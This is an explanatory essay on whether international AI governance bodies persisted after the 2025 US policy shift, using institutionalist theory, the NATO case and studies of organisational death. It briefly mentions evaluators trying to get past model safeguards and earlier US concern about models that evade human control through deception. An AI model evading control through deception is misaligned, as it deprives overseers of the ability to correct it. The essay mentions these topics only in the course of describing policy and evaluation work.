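# Did international AI institutions survive the United States policy shift of 2025?

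## Which AI institutions existed in January 2025, and what did the United States change?

Between 2019 and 2024, governments built a handful of international institutions for artificial intelligence (AI). "Institution" here means any lasting set of rules, routines or offices through which states or agencies handle a problem, with or without a treaty. The institutions in place by January 2025 were a set of principles at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a voluntary code for AI developers from the G7 group of rich democracies, a series of summits, several government offices that test advanced AI models, and a network linking those offices. The United States had helped build all of them.

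In January 2025 Donald Trump began his second term as president, and by September his administration had rejected much of what these institutions were for. This shift tests an old claim in international relations theory, that institutions outlast the interests that created them. But we need to know which interests changed, because if an office survives because the United States still wants its work, that is little evidence that institutions can last without such support.

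### What the newer institutions work on

Most of the institutions founded in 2023 and 2024 deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold. In the United Nations transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, used "frontier" and "most advanced" as synonyms when he briefed the Security Council. A model therefore stops being frontier when newer ones overtake it, and an office that tests frontier models has to keep getting access to new ones.

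A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers pick a capability that worries them, such as finding flaws in software or solving problems in a virology laboratory. They write tasks they can score, run the model on them, and compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. They may also try to get past the model's safeguards through prompting. A high score is good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better prompting or tools might have brought the ability out.

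Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its release, while the company can still add safeguards or delay the release. Outside testers can do this only if the developer gives them early access. In the United States, developers could choose whether to give this access, so an institute's usefulness depended on its relations with a few companies as well as on its budget.

### The institutions in January 2025

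The first Trump administration supported the OECD AI Principles, the oldest of the group. The United States was one of 42 countries that approved them in Paris on 22 May 2019, according to *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), written for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. They come with recommendations to governments on research, skills and cooperation.

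American officials had worked on the text with the OECD beforehand, according to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, announced US support; he played a very different role in 2025. USCIB (2019), a US business association, said its members had also sat in the group of more than 50 experts that scoped the principles.

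OECD recommendations are not usually legally binding. JD Supra's *AI Watch* describes them as political commitments that carry an expectation of effort. The OECD itself, however, rests on a treaty and has a permanent staff, which Alexander counted among its attractions, along with its network of outside academics and technologists. Ministers revised the principles in May 2024 to take account of generative AI, by which time OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. G20 leaders had welcomed a version drawn from the principles in June 2019, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

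Japan started the Hiroshima process in May 2023, while it held the G7 presidency. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The United States helped to negotiate both. In July it had secured voluntary safety commitments from leading American developers, which it presented as a complement to Japan's work. The process has no treaty and no staff of its own. It depends on G7 meetings, whose host changes every year, and on the OECD for much of the technical work.

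Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, convened the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 issued its code. Its original purpose was to get world leaders talking about AI safety, according to NPR (Shivaram, 2025). The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including China. The series has no formal basis beyond repeated meetings, and each host sets its own agenda. It led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, for which Britain provides the secretariat.

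Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley meeting. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million earlier in 2023. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and began with about $10 million from Congress. Its most valuable asset was probably its access to companies' models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release, and by the end of the year it had tested one model from each jointly with its British counterpart.

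These institutes are national offices with permanent staff. No treaty requires them to exist, so each government can close its own. The American institute was especially vulnerable because no statute established it. The Commerce Department had set it up to carry out tasks from a 2023 executive order, which a later president could cancel without Congress.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies made safety commitments there, and ten countries and the European Union declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. The United States did most to turn that declaration into an organisation. At the time of the summit, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced a plan for a network of institutes. Her department and the State Department hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.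 The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten founding members. It had no treaty and almost no secretariat, and it relied on its member institutes for expertise.

Other governments saw the United States as a leader in AI governance right up to the change of president. At a Security Council meeting in December 2024, the British ambassador James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership on the issue, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Diplomats routinely thank whoever is chairing a meeting, as the United States was, but it had in fact led the resolution.

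### The 2025 shift, document by document

The first step came on inauguration day, 20 January 2025, when the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Cullen International's *Countries in the Americas are working towards the transparency and explainability* (2024) summarises the Biden order as requiring companies to share data on how they trained high-risk models and to meet safety standards that federal agencies would develop.

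The revocation alone is weak evidence about AI policy, because Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in the same document. He gave that figure in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

The replacement, which Trump signed three days later, is better evidence. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda to agencies, and the president's advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. The new order does not mention the safety institute or any international body,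 but it still put the institute at risk because the institute's tasks came from the 2023 order, which Trump had just revoked.

Vice President JD Vance told the third summit, in Paris on 11 February 2025, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He promised that American technology would remain the world's gold standard and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also suggested that large companies were asking for safety rules to protect their market position.

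The speech was less absolute than its best-known lines suggest. Vance said that the United States wanted partners, that international regulatory regimes should foster AI instead of strangling it, and that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". The United States still did not join the more than 60 nations that signed the summit's joint statement, according to the Associated Press (2025).

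The action plan followed on 23 July 2025. It opens with a race for global dominance, which it justifies partly on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" (White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025)). The section on international bodies, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among those that had proposed AI governance frameworks. The administration complained that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" at odds with American values, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It did not name the Hiroshima code, but that is a G7 code of conduct.

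The plan has less legal force than the January order because its instructions to agencies are "recommended policy actions". But it is much more specific, which makes it the best single guide to what the administration wanted.

Kratsios, by then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the bluntest statement at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He said that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international organisations "to assert centralized control in global governance of AI". The UN's automatic transcript and its press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, both have this wording. Axios (2025) printed "centralized control and global governance", which is a broader rejection. The broader version was US policy by February 2026, when AFP (2026) quoted him rejecting global governance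 of AI outright.

### Which interests changed

The clearest change was that Washington became less interested in reducing AI risk as a broad category. The 2023 order had applied to models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The action plan's section on frontier risk covers the weapons and cyberattacks but not the evasion of human control. Kratsios went further at the Security Council, where he called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation and a danger to progress, listing it with social equity and "climate catastrophism". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the administration's hostility to global rules with this scepticism, because a government that doubts large-scale risks sees less need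 for joint rules against them.

Some of the research survived under a different justification. The plan includes a Pentagon-led programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on controlling AI systems, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.

The administration also changed its approach to joint rules, though it did not give up on cooperation. In 2023 and 2024 the United States had negotiated and signed common texts with other governments. In its 2025 documents, the administration favoured arrangements that the United States designs and others join. Under the plan, the United States would export complete packages of American AI technology to countries in its "AI alliance". It would also press allies to copy US export controls, using tools such as secondary tariffs, and would avoid relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies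 to spread those controls.

The US government remained concerned about cyber and biological threats. The plan gives the US institute, under its new name, the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for work with allies to spread such screening abroad. The institute's survival alone is therefore a poor test of the persistence claim, because a government that still wanted cyber and biological testing had an ordinary reason to keep the people who could do it. The institute's work on other risks, the summits' original safety agenda and the G7 code are better tests, because the administration had turned against the aims behind them.

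Competition with China also continued under both administrations. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Trump plan proposed to tighten enforcement and extend the controls to more chipmaking equipment. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, saw the whole plan as focused on supremacy in the race with China. The plan also gave the institute related work, including testing Chinese models for censorship and hidden security flaws.

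Influence over international standards is the hardest interest to classify. In 2019 Alexander valued the OECD as a place where the United States could promote a pro-innovation agenda among democracies. The 2025 plan has much the same aim. It calls for the State and Commerce Departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence, which requires the United States to stay in those bodies. But CSIS read Kratsios's speech, given two months after the plan, as a sign that the administration would rather shrink their role. The speech may have been aimed mainly at the UN, where the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance only a month earlier. The plan, however, lists the UN, the OECD and the G7 together without distinguishing between them. By September 2025 the administration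 still wanted to shape the standards, but it had given conflicting signals about whether it would do so inside the existing bodies or outside them.

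## Why would an institution outlast the interests that created it?

The claim that institutions outlast the interests behind them owes most to Robert Keohane, an American political scientist who was writing about trade and money. After the Second World War, the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. By the early 1980s, it was less dominant than in the 1950s and less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. Some scholars held that an open world economy needs a hegemon, a state powerful enough to set and maintain the rules, so the postwar institutions should have decayed as American dominance declined. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that governments had good reasons to keep these institutions anyway.

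Keohane accepted the main premise of his realist opponents, who see world politics as a contest among self-interested states with no government above them. He tried to show that even such states would build and keep institutions, for reasons other than goodwill. Scholars now call this theory neoliberal institutionalism, or institutionalism for short.

### What institutions supply, and why they are hard to build

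Keohane borrowed his starting point from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, leaving each $5,000 better off. Coase concluded that people can bargain their way to an efficient result whoever the law favours. But he assumed a clear legal framework, perfect information and costless bargaining. Keohane pointed out that governments can't rely on a court to enforce their agreements, know too little about each other's intentions, and find negotiations expensive. So they often miss deals that would have benefited all of them.

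Institutions make such deals easier because their rules let each government know what to expect from the others. They rarely work by force, since a sovereign state can always break the rules. Negotiation also takes less effort with each new issue, because members already have a forum, a secretariat and some agreed principles and don't have to settle those again.

Keohane thought information mattered most. A person buying a used car may turn down a good one for fear that the seller knows about hidden faults. Governments turn down good agreements for the same reason. An institution can reduce this problem by giving its members the same facts and setting standards for judging each other's conduct. It also brings working-level officials into regular contact. Keohane noted that these officials sometimes see other governments' confidential papers, and that they form informal coalitions across borders.

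Institutions are hard to create because their founders have to negotiate without the trust and information that the institution will later supply. In Keohane's account, shared interests are necessary but not enough. Creating an institution may also take a hegemon's active effort, as it did for the IMF and GATT, or a sudden crisis, like the one that led to the International Energy Agency in the 1970s.

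Once an institution is running, its members have the contacts and information that its founders lacked. Keohane concluded that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, and so can survive in conditions too poor to have produced them. He found a parallel in Oliver Williamson's model of industries with only a few firms, in which cooperation needs much better conditions to start than to continue.

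Keohane expected a long lag between the decline of American dominance and the disruption of the postwar institutions he was studying, because governments had built networks around them that were extremely dense by historical standards. He did not expect the institutions to stay as they were. The United States unilaterally broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements in August 1971, and the trade and monetary rules both weakened during that decade, but the organisations at the centre of those rules survived.

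### Lost power and lost interest

In 2025 the United States was still strong enough to support AI institutions but had turned against some of their aims, whereas Keohane's main case was a country that had become too weak to support international institutions. His argument is much stronger for a loss of power than for a change in aims, because it assumes that members still want roughly what the institution provides. He wrote that governments "in general sympathy" with the rules have reason to preserve them, even at some sacrifice. He thought a self-interested government would drop an institution that stood alone once some alternative served the government better.

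Such a government may hold back because its partners could retaliate on other issues it cares about, or because it could lose the reputation for reliability that helps it make future agreements. Keohane had little faith in retaliation. GATT members had used the agreement's provisions for it only once, and ineffectively. He relied more on reputation, which affects the rule-breaker directly. However, a government risks its reputation mainly when it breaks a commitment, and most of the AI institutions involved few commitments that anyone could break, so the United States could skip a summit without violating anything.

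The other members' problem is closer to the one Keohane studied, because they still want the institution but have lost the state that did most to build it. In a passage that institutionalists quote less often, he warned that when governments share research and development, weak states can gain a lot but contribute little, so they are more eager than strong states to join and less willing to spend money. He wrote that the enterprise fails without the strong states. That could easily apply to a network for testing AI models, since many of the leading developers are American.

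### Krasner's lags

Stephen Krasner, another American political scientist, came to a similar conclusion from the realist side. He and Keohane both wrote about "regimes", a term that covers principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures as well as formal organisations. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) describes regimes as "intervening variables" between basic causes, such as power and interest, and the behaviour that results. If regimes only passed on the effects of power, they would change whenever power changed.

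The historical record did not fit the claim that the world economy is most open when a hegemon is on the rise. Krasner tested this claim in a 1976 article. Keohane (2010), reviewing his colleague's work in *Stephen Krasner*, reports that it held in only three of the six periods Krasner examined, and that Krasner himself admitted the timing did not match.

*Regimes and the limits of realism* (Krasner, 1982) compares power and regimes to tectonic plates. When states set up a regime, it fits the distribution of power at the time. Power then shifts while the regime stays much the same, and pressure builds until the regime changes suddenly. Krasner calls this delay a lag. He also describes feedback, in which a regime changes the conditions that produced it. According to Keohane, a regime can do this by altering what its members want, giving some of them a new source of power, or changing how strong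 they are relative to each other.

Early survival is hard to interpret because institutions can lag behind changes in the interests that created them. If an institution still exists a year after its main backer loses interest, its members may have decided that it is worth keeping, or the loss of support may not have brought it down yet. The record of AI institutions after the 2025 shift covers less than two years, while Keohane and Krasner developed their theory by looking at decades. An early collapse would be more informative, because both of them expected established institutions to last for a while after interests changed.

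In his 1985 book *Structural Conflict*, Krasner kept the realist view that powerful states can destroy regimes that work against their interests, but he also wrote that established regimes have inertia "if only because of sunk costs and the absence of alternatives". Of these two causes, only the absence of alternatives gives a government a good reason to keep supporting a regime.

### Past spending and replacement cost

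A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can get back, so having spent a lot on an institution is no reason to keep spending on it. Keohane knew this, and took his explanation of why institutions last from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. Past spending can leave behind something useful, such as trained staff or a good reputation. If the old way of working therefore takes less money or effort than a new one, people will tend to keep to it because of what they have now, regardless of what they spent to get it.

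The persistence claim therefore depends on what it would take to build an equivalent institution now, which can be very different from what it took to build the original. A government might have spent heavily on a testing laboratory that it could now copy cheaply. Or it might have spent little to get an agreement during a crisis, when every other government was willing to sign, and find that no amount of money would get the same signatures today.

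A simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose an existing institution is worth v a year to a state, and a new one that fits its present needs better would be worth w. Either costs m a year to run. Building the new one costs K, and the interest rate is r, so the building cost amounts to rK a year. The state has three options:

- Closing the institution leaves it with nothing.
- Keeping it yields v − m a year.
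- Replacing it yields w − m − rK a year.

Keeping the old institution is best if it is worth more than its upkeep (v > m) and if a new one would improve on it by less than the yearly cost of building (w − v < rK). Neither condition depends on what the state spent in the past.

In an invented example, v is 12, m is 10, K is 100 and r is 5%. The old institution yields 2 a year (12 − 10). Building another would cost the equivalent of 5 a year (5% of 100), so a replacement is worthwhile only if it is worth more than 17 (12 + 5). The state should therefore turn down a new design worth 15, even though it is better than the old one.

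This state would not build its current institution if it had none. Building one makes sense only if it is worth more than 15, the sum of its upkeep and the yearly building cost. Once it exists, it only has to be worth more than its upkeep of 10. If its worth is between 10 and 15, the state keeps an institution it would not build, which illustrates Keohane's claim. The width of that range is the yearly building cost, rK.

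If the state's interests change so that the institution is worth only 7 a year, keeping it loses 3 a year, and on this year's figures the state should close it. But the state may need the institution again, and rebuilding it would cost 100. Ignoring discounting, the state should keep the institution idling if the yearly chance of needing it again is above 3/100, or 3%. A government can think a future need is unlikely and still meet that test. The calculation assumes that the idle institution keeps its abilities. If the specialists leave and the partners stop calling, the state is paying 3 a year for an institution it would largely have to rebuild anyway.

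All of this depends on K being large. The next table varies only the cost of building, with upkeep fixed at 10 and the interest rate at 5%.

| Cost of building (K) | Value needed to justify building from nothing | Value a replacement needs if the old institution is worth 12 | Yearly chance of renewed need that justifies keeping it if its value falls to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 15 | Above 17 | Above 3% |
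| 20 | Above 11 | Above 13 | Above 15% |
| 2 | Above 10.1 | Above 12.1 | No chance is high enough |

With K at 2, the state should close the institution as soon as it is worth less than its upkeep, rebuild it if needed, and replace it for almost any improvement. Keohane made the same point. He observed that if institutions took no effort to build, there would be little point in having them, because governments could make a new agreement whenever a problem arose. The difficulty of building institutions helps existing ones last.

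The claim that institutions persist because they are hard to replace is weak for those that were easy to build, as several of the AI institutions seem to have been. On this reasoning, we shouldn't expect them to last long once their main backer loses interest. If they do last, it may be for some other reason.

But a small budget does not always mean a small K. Getting the United States and China to sign the same text again, as they did at Bletchley, might be very difficult. A testing office's agreements with AI companies might be just as hard to replace. The model also leaves out a risk that raises K for every member, because it describes one state deciding alone. Members who abandon a joint institution have to bargain over what comes next, and they may fail to agree or end up with something worse.

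### General and specific assets

The model so far leaves out reform of the existing institution, which governments often choose. Keohane thought it rational to modify an unsatisfactory institution, where possible, before abandoning it, and concluded that institutions tend to evolve rather than die. In the invented example, suppose that reforms costing 20 would raise the institution's value from 12 to 14. They would cost the equivalent of 1 a year and add 2, so they would be worthwhile, whereas building a new institution worth 14 would not. A high replacement cost can therefore protect an organisation's existence without protecting its purpose. Whether that purpose changes then depends on the cost of adapting the organisation.

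Celeste Wallander, a political scientist who studied security institutions, tried to explain why that cost varies. In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), she accepted Keohane's reasoning but thought it incomplete. It does not predict which institutions will last. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, was also an established institution, and it disappeared. Researchers also cannot easily measure what an institution is worth to its members compared with a new one, and it is too easy to infer from an institution's survival that its members valued it. The model above has the same weakness, since nobody can look up the values of v or K.

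Wallander answered this question by looking at an institution's assets, by which she meant its rules, norms and procedures. General assets are useful for many purposes, while specific assets work very well for one purpose, place or relationship and lose much of their value when that changes. In her example of American forces in the Pacific, naval bases are specific assets because they tie a navy to certain places and host countries, and aircraft carriers are general assets because they can go wherever they are needed. An institution's general assets are mostly ways of sharing information, reaching decisions and carrying them out.

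She expected institutions with many general assets to be easy to adapt, and so more likely to survive a change in their members' needs. Specific assets can also survive if the new problem resembles the old one. The Pacific bases, for example, would keep their value if the United States came to worry about China as it once had about the Soviet Union.

An AI testing office has both kinds of assets. Staff who can design and run evaluations could move from one risk to another fairly easily, but a procedure written for a single risk would be harder to reuse.

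### The dispute over NATO

Wallander's test case was NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949. Its members had allied mainly to deter the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist in 1991. Ten years later NATO still existed and had admitted new members, although several realists had predicted that it would end too.

In *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, Robert McCalla (1996) found that realist theory helps to explain why alliances form and how long they last but has trouble explaining NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse. According to theories of organisations, large bureaucracies tend to resist being closed, but NATO's members could still have ended it. McCalla thought institutionalism explained more, because NATO was one part of a broad relationship among its members that covered many issues and several levels of government.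 This explanation is closer to Keohane's point about links between issues than to his point about the difficulty of building institutions. It also suggests that an institution with few ties to anything else would be easier to abandon.

Wallander sorted the alliance's Cold War assets into three groups. Some were specific to the Soviet threat, such as its plans for nuclear escalation and the large forces stationed near the border between the two Germanies. Others were specific to mistrust among the members, above all the arrangements that let West Germany rearm without its own general staff. The rest were general, including the council where members consulted, the joint military command, and common standards that let their forces work together.

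She then reasoned that, if her theory was right, NATO should have been shedding the assets it had built against the Soviet Union, turning its general assets to new problems, and building on its methods for managing mistrust. If it had survived by putting its Soviet-specific assets to new uses, or had failed to mobilise the general ones, that would have counted against her theory.

The evidence mostly fitted this explanation. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000. NATO reduced its deployed shorter-range nuclear weapons by 80% and its command headquarters from 65 to 20. It was badly prepared for the wars in Yugoslavia, because in 1992 and 1993 its members had still practised only collective defence. By late 1995, however, they could use an existing headquarters to run a peacekeeping force in Bosnia. They also opened much of their planning and training to former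 enemies through the Partnership for Peace programme. That meant sharing technical standards that NATO had kept secret for forty years, because a joint exercise fails if one army's fuel hoses don't fit another's vehicles.

Some of the best evidence comes from Wallander's interviews with fifteen American officials and one outside analyst. One official said that NATO members often settled routine matters by silence. The secretary-general's office would circulate a proposal and treat it as agreed unless someone objected, and over the years governments had become reluctant to object. Another official, who took part in the decisions, said that Washington tried to adapt existing institutions rather than replace them because NATO's joint command had taken so long to build.

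Wallander counts Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the period, among those who had predicted NATO's end. In *NATO Expansion*, Waltz acknowledged the criticism that NATO's survival contradicted realist expectations. He replied, there and in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, that NATO had lasted because it served American interests, chiefly by preserving US influence over European foreign and military policy. He argued that strong states create institutions and keep them for their own purposes, so he saw NATO's survival as evidence of American power, not of the durability of institutions. He also found no sign that institutions in general had led states to put international concerns ahead of national interests.

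That last finding barely weakens Keohane's argument, in which states pursue their own interests throughout. The explanation of NATO is a more serious challenge, and Wallander conceded part of it. The officials she cited agreed that in the early 1990s the alliance survived through inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear, and she described American leadership as central to this. But she denied that American power was a sufficient explanation. The European Union and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe both became stronger in the 1990s, although the United States had done little for either.

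This answers the claim that Washington decides which institutions survive. It doesn't rule out the broader claim that each institution needs some powerful backer, since Wallander herself called French and German commitment essential to the European Union. Her better argument is that without NATO's existing structure, the United States could not have created the same assets in the 1990s and might not have tried. If so, American interests explain why Washington wanted a security institution in Europe, but it kept NATO in particular because a replacement would have been hard to create.

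As Thomas Risse-Kappen argued, realist theory also does not determine whether NATO should have endured. Realists could have attributed a collapse to the loss of the Soviet threat, and Waltz could attribute the alliance's survival to American interests. Wallander saw that institutionalists are open to much the same complaint. She also admitted that a single surviving alliance cannot show that general assets make the difference between survival and collapse, because it offers no case of collapse for comparison.

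NATO is also a limited test because the United States supported the alliance throughout the 1990s. The case cannot show what happens when the strongest member turns against an institution's purpose, as the United States did with the AI summits and the G7 code in 2025. If Waltz was right, those institutions should have faded unless another strong state had its own reasons to maintain them. Under Keohane's argument, the remaining members could carry on if they still shared an interest in the work and would find it hard to start again.

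## How can real persistence be told from an empty shell?

The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states, dates from 1988. Its members did not meet in full between 1994 and 2012, but nobody dissolved it, and a widely used dataset lists it as existing. The political scientist Julia Gray uses the case in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) to show how little we can infer about cooperation from an organisation's existence.

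The result for AI institutions also depends on how survival is defined. Counting every institution that still has a name as a survivor would almost guarantee the finding that they persisted, while counting any change of purpose as a death would almost rule it out. A fair test needs several measures, fixed before anyone looks at the results.

### Six measures of survival

| Measure | What counts as persistence | How it can mislead |
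|---|---|---|
| Formal survival | The institution exists under some name, and nobody has dissolved it | Closing an office takes a decision, while leaving it idle takes none |
| Membership | Its earlier members still belong and send people who can make decisions | A government can stay on the list and send junior officials |
| Money and staff | Its budget and its number of specialists hold up | The money may now pay for something else |
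| Output | It still produces the tests, reports or agreements it was set up to produce | A busy institution may have little effect |
| Access to AI models | Developers still give its testers new frontier models, early enough to matter | A signed agreement doesn't show which models a company handed over, or when |
| Fidelity to purpose | Its work still addresses the problem in its founding documents | A vague founding text can cover almost any later work |

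An institution that passes only the first measure has survived formally. To have survived functionally, it must still do the work it was built for, which requires passing the other five. Access to models matters for the testing institutes and the network linking them, but a summit can do its job without it. In a later guide for policymakers, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) recommends tailoring measures to the institution in this way. She starts from meetings and outputs, but suggests counting resolved cases for a court and loans for a development bank. She also notes that the seniority of delegations can be more informative than the number of meetings.

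Her guide compares each organisation with its own past. That is hard here, because most of the AI institutions had barely a year of normal operation before 2025. The American institute had tested two companies' models by the end of 2024, so a few tests a year later would look like rapid growth. A new office should be growing anyway, so flat output could be a sign of trouble.

Low output doesn't always mean failure either. Gray points out that a dormant organisation can cheaply preserve legal authority, institutional memory and the means of coordination until governments want them again. The previous section made this case for idling, which also holds only while the organisation keeps its abilities.

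A new name doesn't show how an institution does on any of the six measures. Governments in Central America have given their integration scheme three names with little change in its members or mandate, and Central Asian governments went through five versions of theirs in about twenty years. Gray sees such renaming as a common way of trying to revive stalled organisations. But a new name can also mark a real change, as when the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which had administered American aid under the Marshall Plan, became the OECD in 1961 with a wider membership and different work. An organisation can also change its purpose and keep its name, as the YMCA did when it turned from a mainly religious mission to general community work.

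### How often international organisations die

Gray's 2018 study covers 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed for at least free trade among their members. For each year she checked whether the organisation was active, using mainly a standard yearbook. She then compared trade among its members with the amount a statistical model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language.

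An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once in the year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the yearbook left it out or called it inactive. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. An organisation could recover, as the Arab Maghreb Union did when it went from zombie back to alive in 2013.

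The zombie figure depends heavily on the trade test, which cannot show that an organisation caused the trade. An organisation whose members would trade a lot anyway needs only one meeting a year to count as "alive". The test also leaves out other kinds of useful work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after it was founded in 1975, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping structure. Gray recognised this problem and tried to control for it. The problem is also a good reason to record the AI institutions' output separately from their fidelity to purpose.

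Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) studied intergovernmental organisations of every kind and found that 218 of 561 created between 1815 and 2005 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite this figure to show that it is not new for governments to disband such organisations. The 218 include organisations whose members dissolved them (58), merged them into others (40) or replaced them with successors that had a substantially different role or membership (61). Another 48 faded away, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni defined as more than ten years without activity.

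The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them died within ten years of being founded. Every organisation in the sample was founded in 2005 or earlier, so all of them could have lasted ten years by 2015, and only about 8% did not. Technical and scientific organisations were among the least likely to die, and governments often replaced those that did. In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

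Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra of Maastricht University asked which designs help an organisation survive such shocks. They drew a sample of 150 from a list of 534, balanced it by region and policy field, and made sure it included prominent cases such as the UN and NATO. They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, no secretariat, or no plenary meeting for ten years, unless another body had taken over its work. By 2014, 89 of the 150 still existed and 36 were dead. Members had replaced 16 and folded nine into existing organisations.

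They then estimated how each feature changed the risk that an organisation that had lasted until a given year would end in that year. Staff size had the clearest effect. Their estimates imply that an organisation with more than 50 staff had a yearly risk of ending between 77% and 90% lower than a smaller one, depending on the period and the other factors in the model. Clauses that let members withdraw or change the treaty made no clear difference.

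Organisations with elaborate structures and strong powers, such as dispute settlement, had a yearly risk of replacement about 80% lower than simpler ones, but their risk of death was not clearly lower. Debre and Dijkstra had expected this. The cost of building a successor matters to governments that want one, but the original investment is a sunk cost to governments that want no replacement. The model in the previous section leads to the same conclusion. This evidence supports a narrow version of the persistence claim, in which replacement costs deter governments from building a new organisation but do much less to stop them from abandoning the old one.

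The study included only 36 deaths and 16 replacements, so it could easily have missed some real effects. Powerful states give more staff to the organisations they value, so their support could partly explain the staff result. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and say they have established a relationship but not its cause.

### Do these findings apply to the AI institutions?

Only the OECD would qualify for studies like these, and its AI principles are one of its many products. The summits and the Hiroshima process have no secretariat, the network has almost none, and the testing institutes are national offices. Gray says her categories are mainly for organisations that have had an office, a yearly budget and permanent employees, and that other kinds of cooperation would need different criteria. Her distinction between existing and working applies to the AI institutions, but the percentages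 she found do not apply to them.

The ten-year rule is also useless for such young bodies. The network first met in November 2024, and if its members stopped meeting tomorrow, it would not count as dead under that rule until the mid-2030s. A series of summits can end because nobody offers to host the next one. For informal institutions, a missed meeting, an unfilled chair or a report that never appears is a better warning sign.

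By Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures, more than nine in ten formal organisations reach the age of ten, so an AI institution's survival two years after the 2025 shift is unsurprising and proves little. Informal bodies may well close sooner, since they have no staff to defend them, but none of these studies measures how much sooner. We will learn more from what the institutions do and who still takes part than from how many remain.

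### Conversion, layering and drift

A simple count of living and dead organisations leaves out most of what happens to institutions. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen study change in the economic institutions of rich democracies. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity*, complain that researchers tend to understate it, or to treat every change as a minor adjustment that keeps the existing system going. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, build on their work and describe four kinds of change:

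- **Displacement** removes the old rules and puts new ones in their place. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when people gradually move over to a competing institution.
- **Layering** adds new rules to the old ones. A school system might keep its neighbourhood schools but add vouchers for other schools, which could slowly undermine the original arrangement.
- **Drift** happens when the rules stay the same while the world changes around them. Japan's governing party benefited for years from electoral districts that it had not redrawn as people moved to the cities.
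- **Conversion** turns existing rules to new purposes. Nobody has to rewrite them, because the people in charge interpret and apply them differently.

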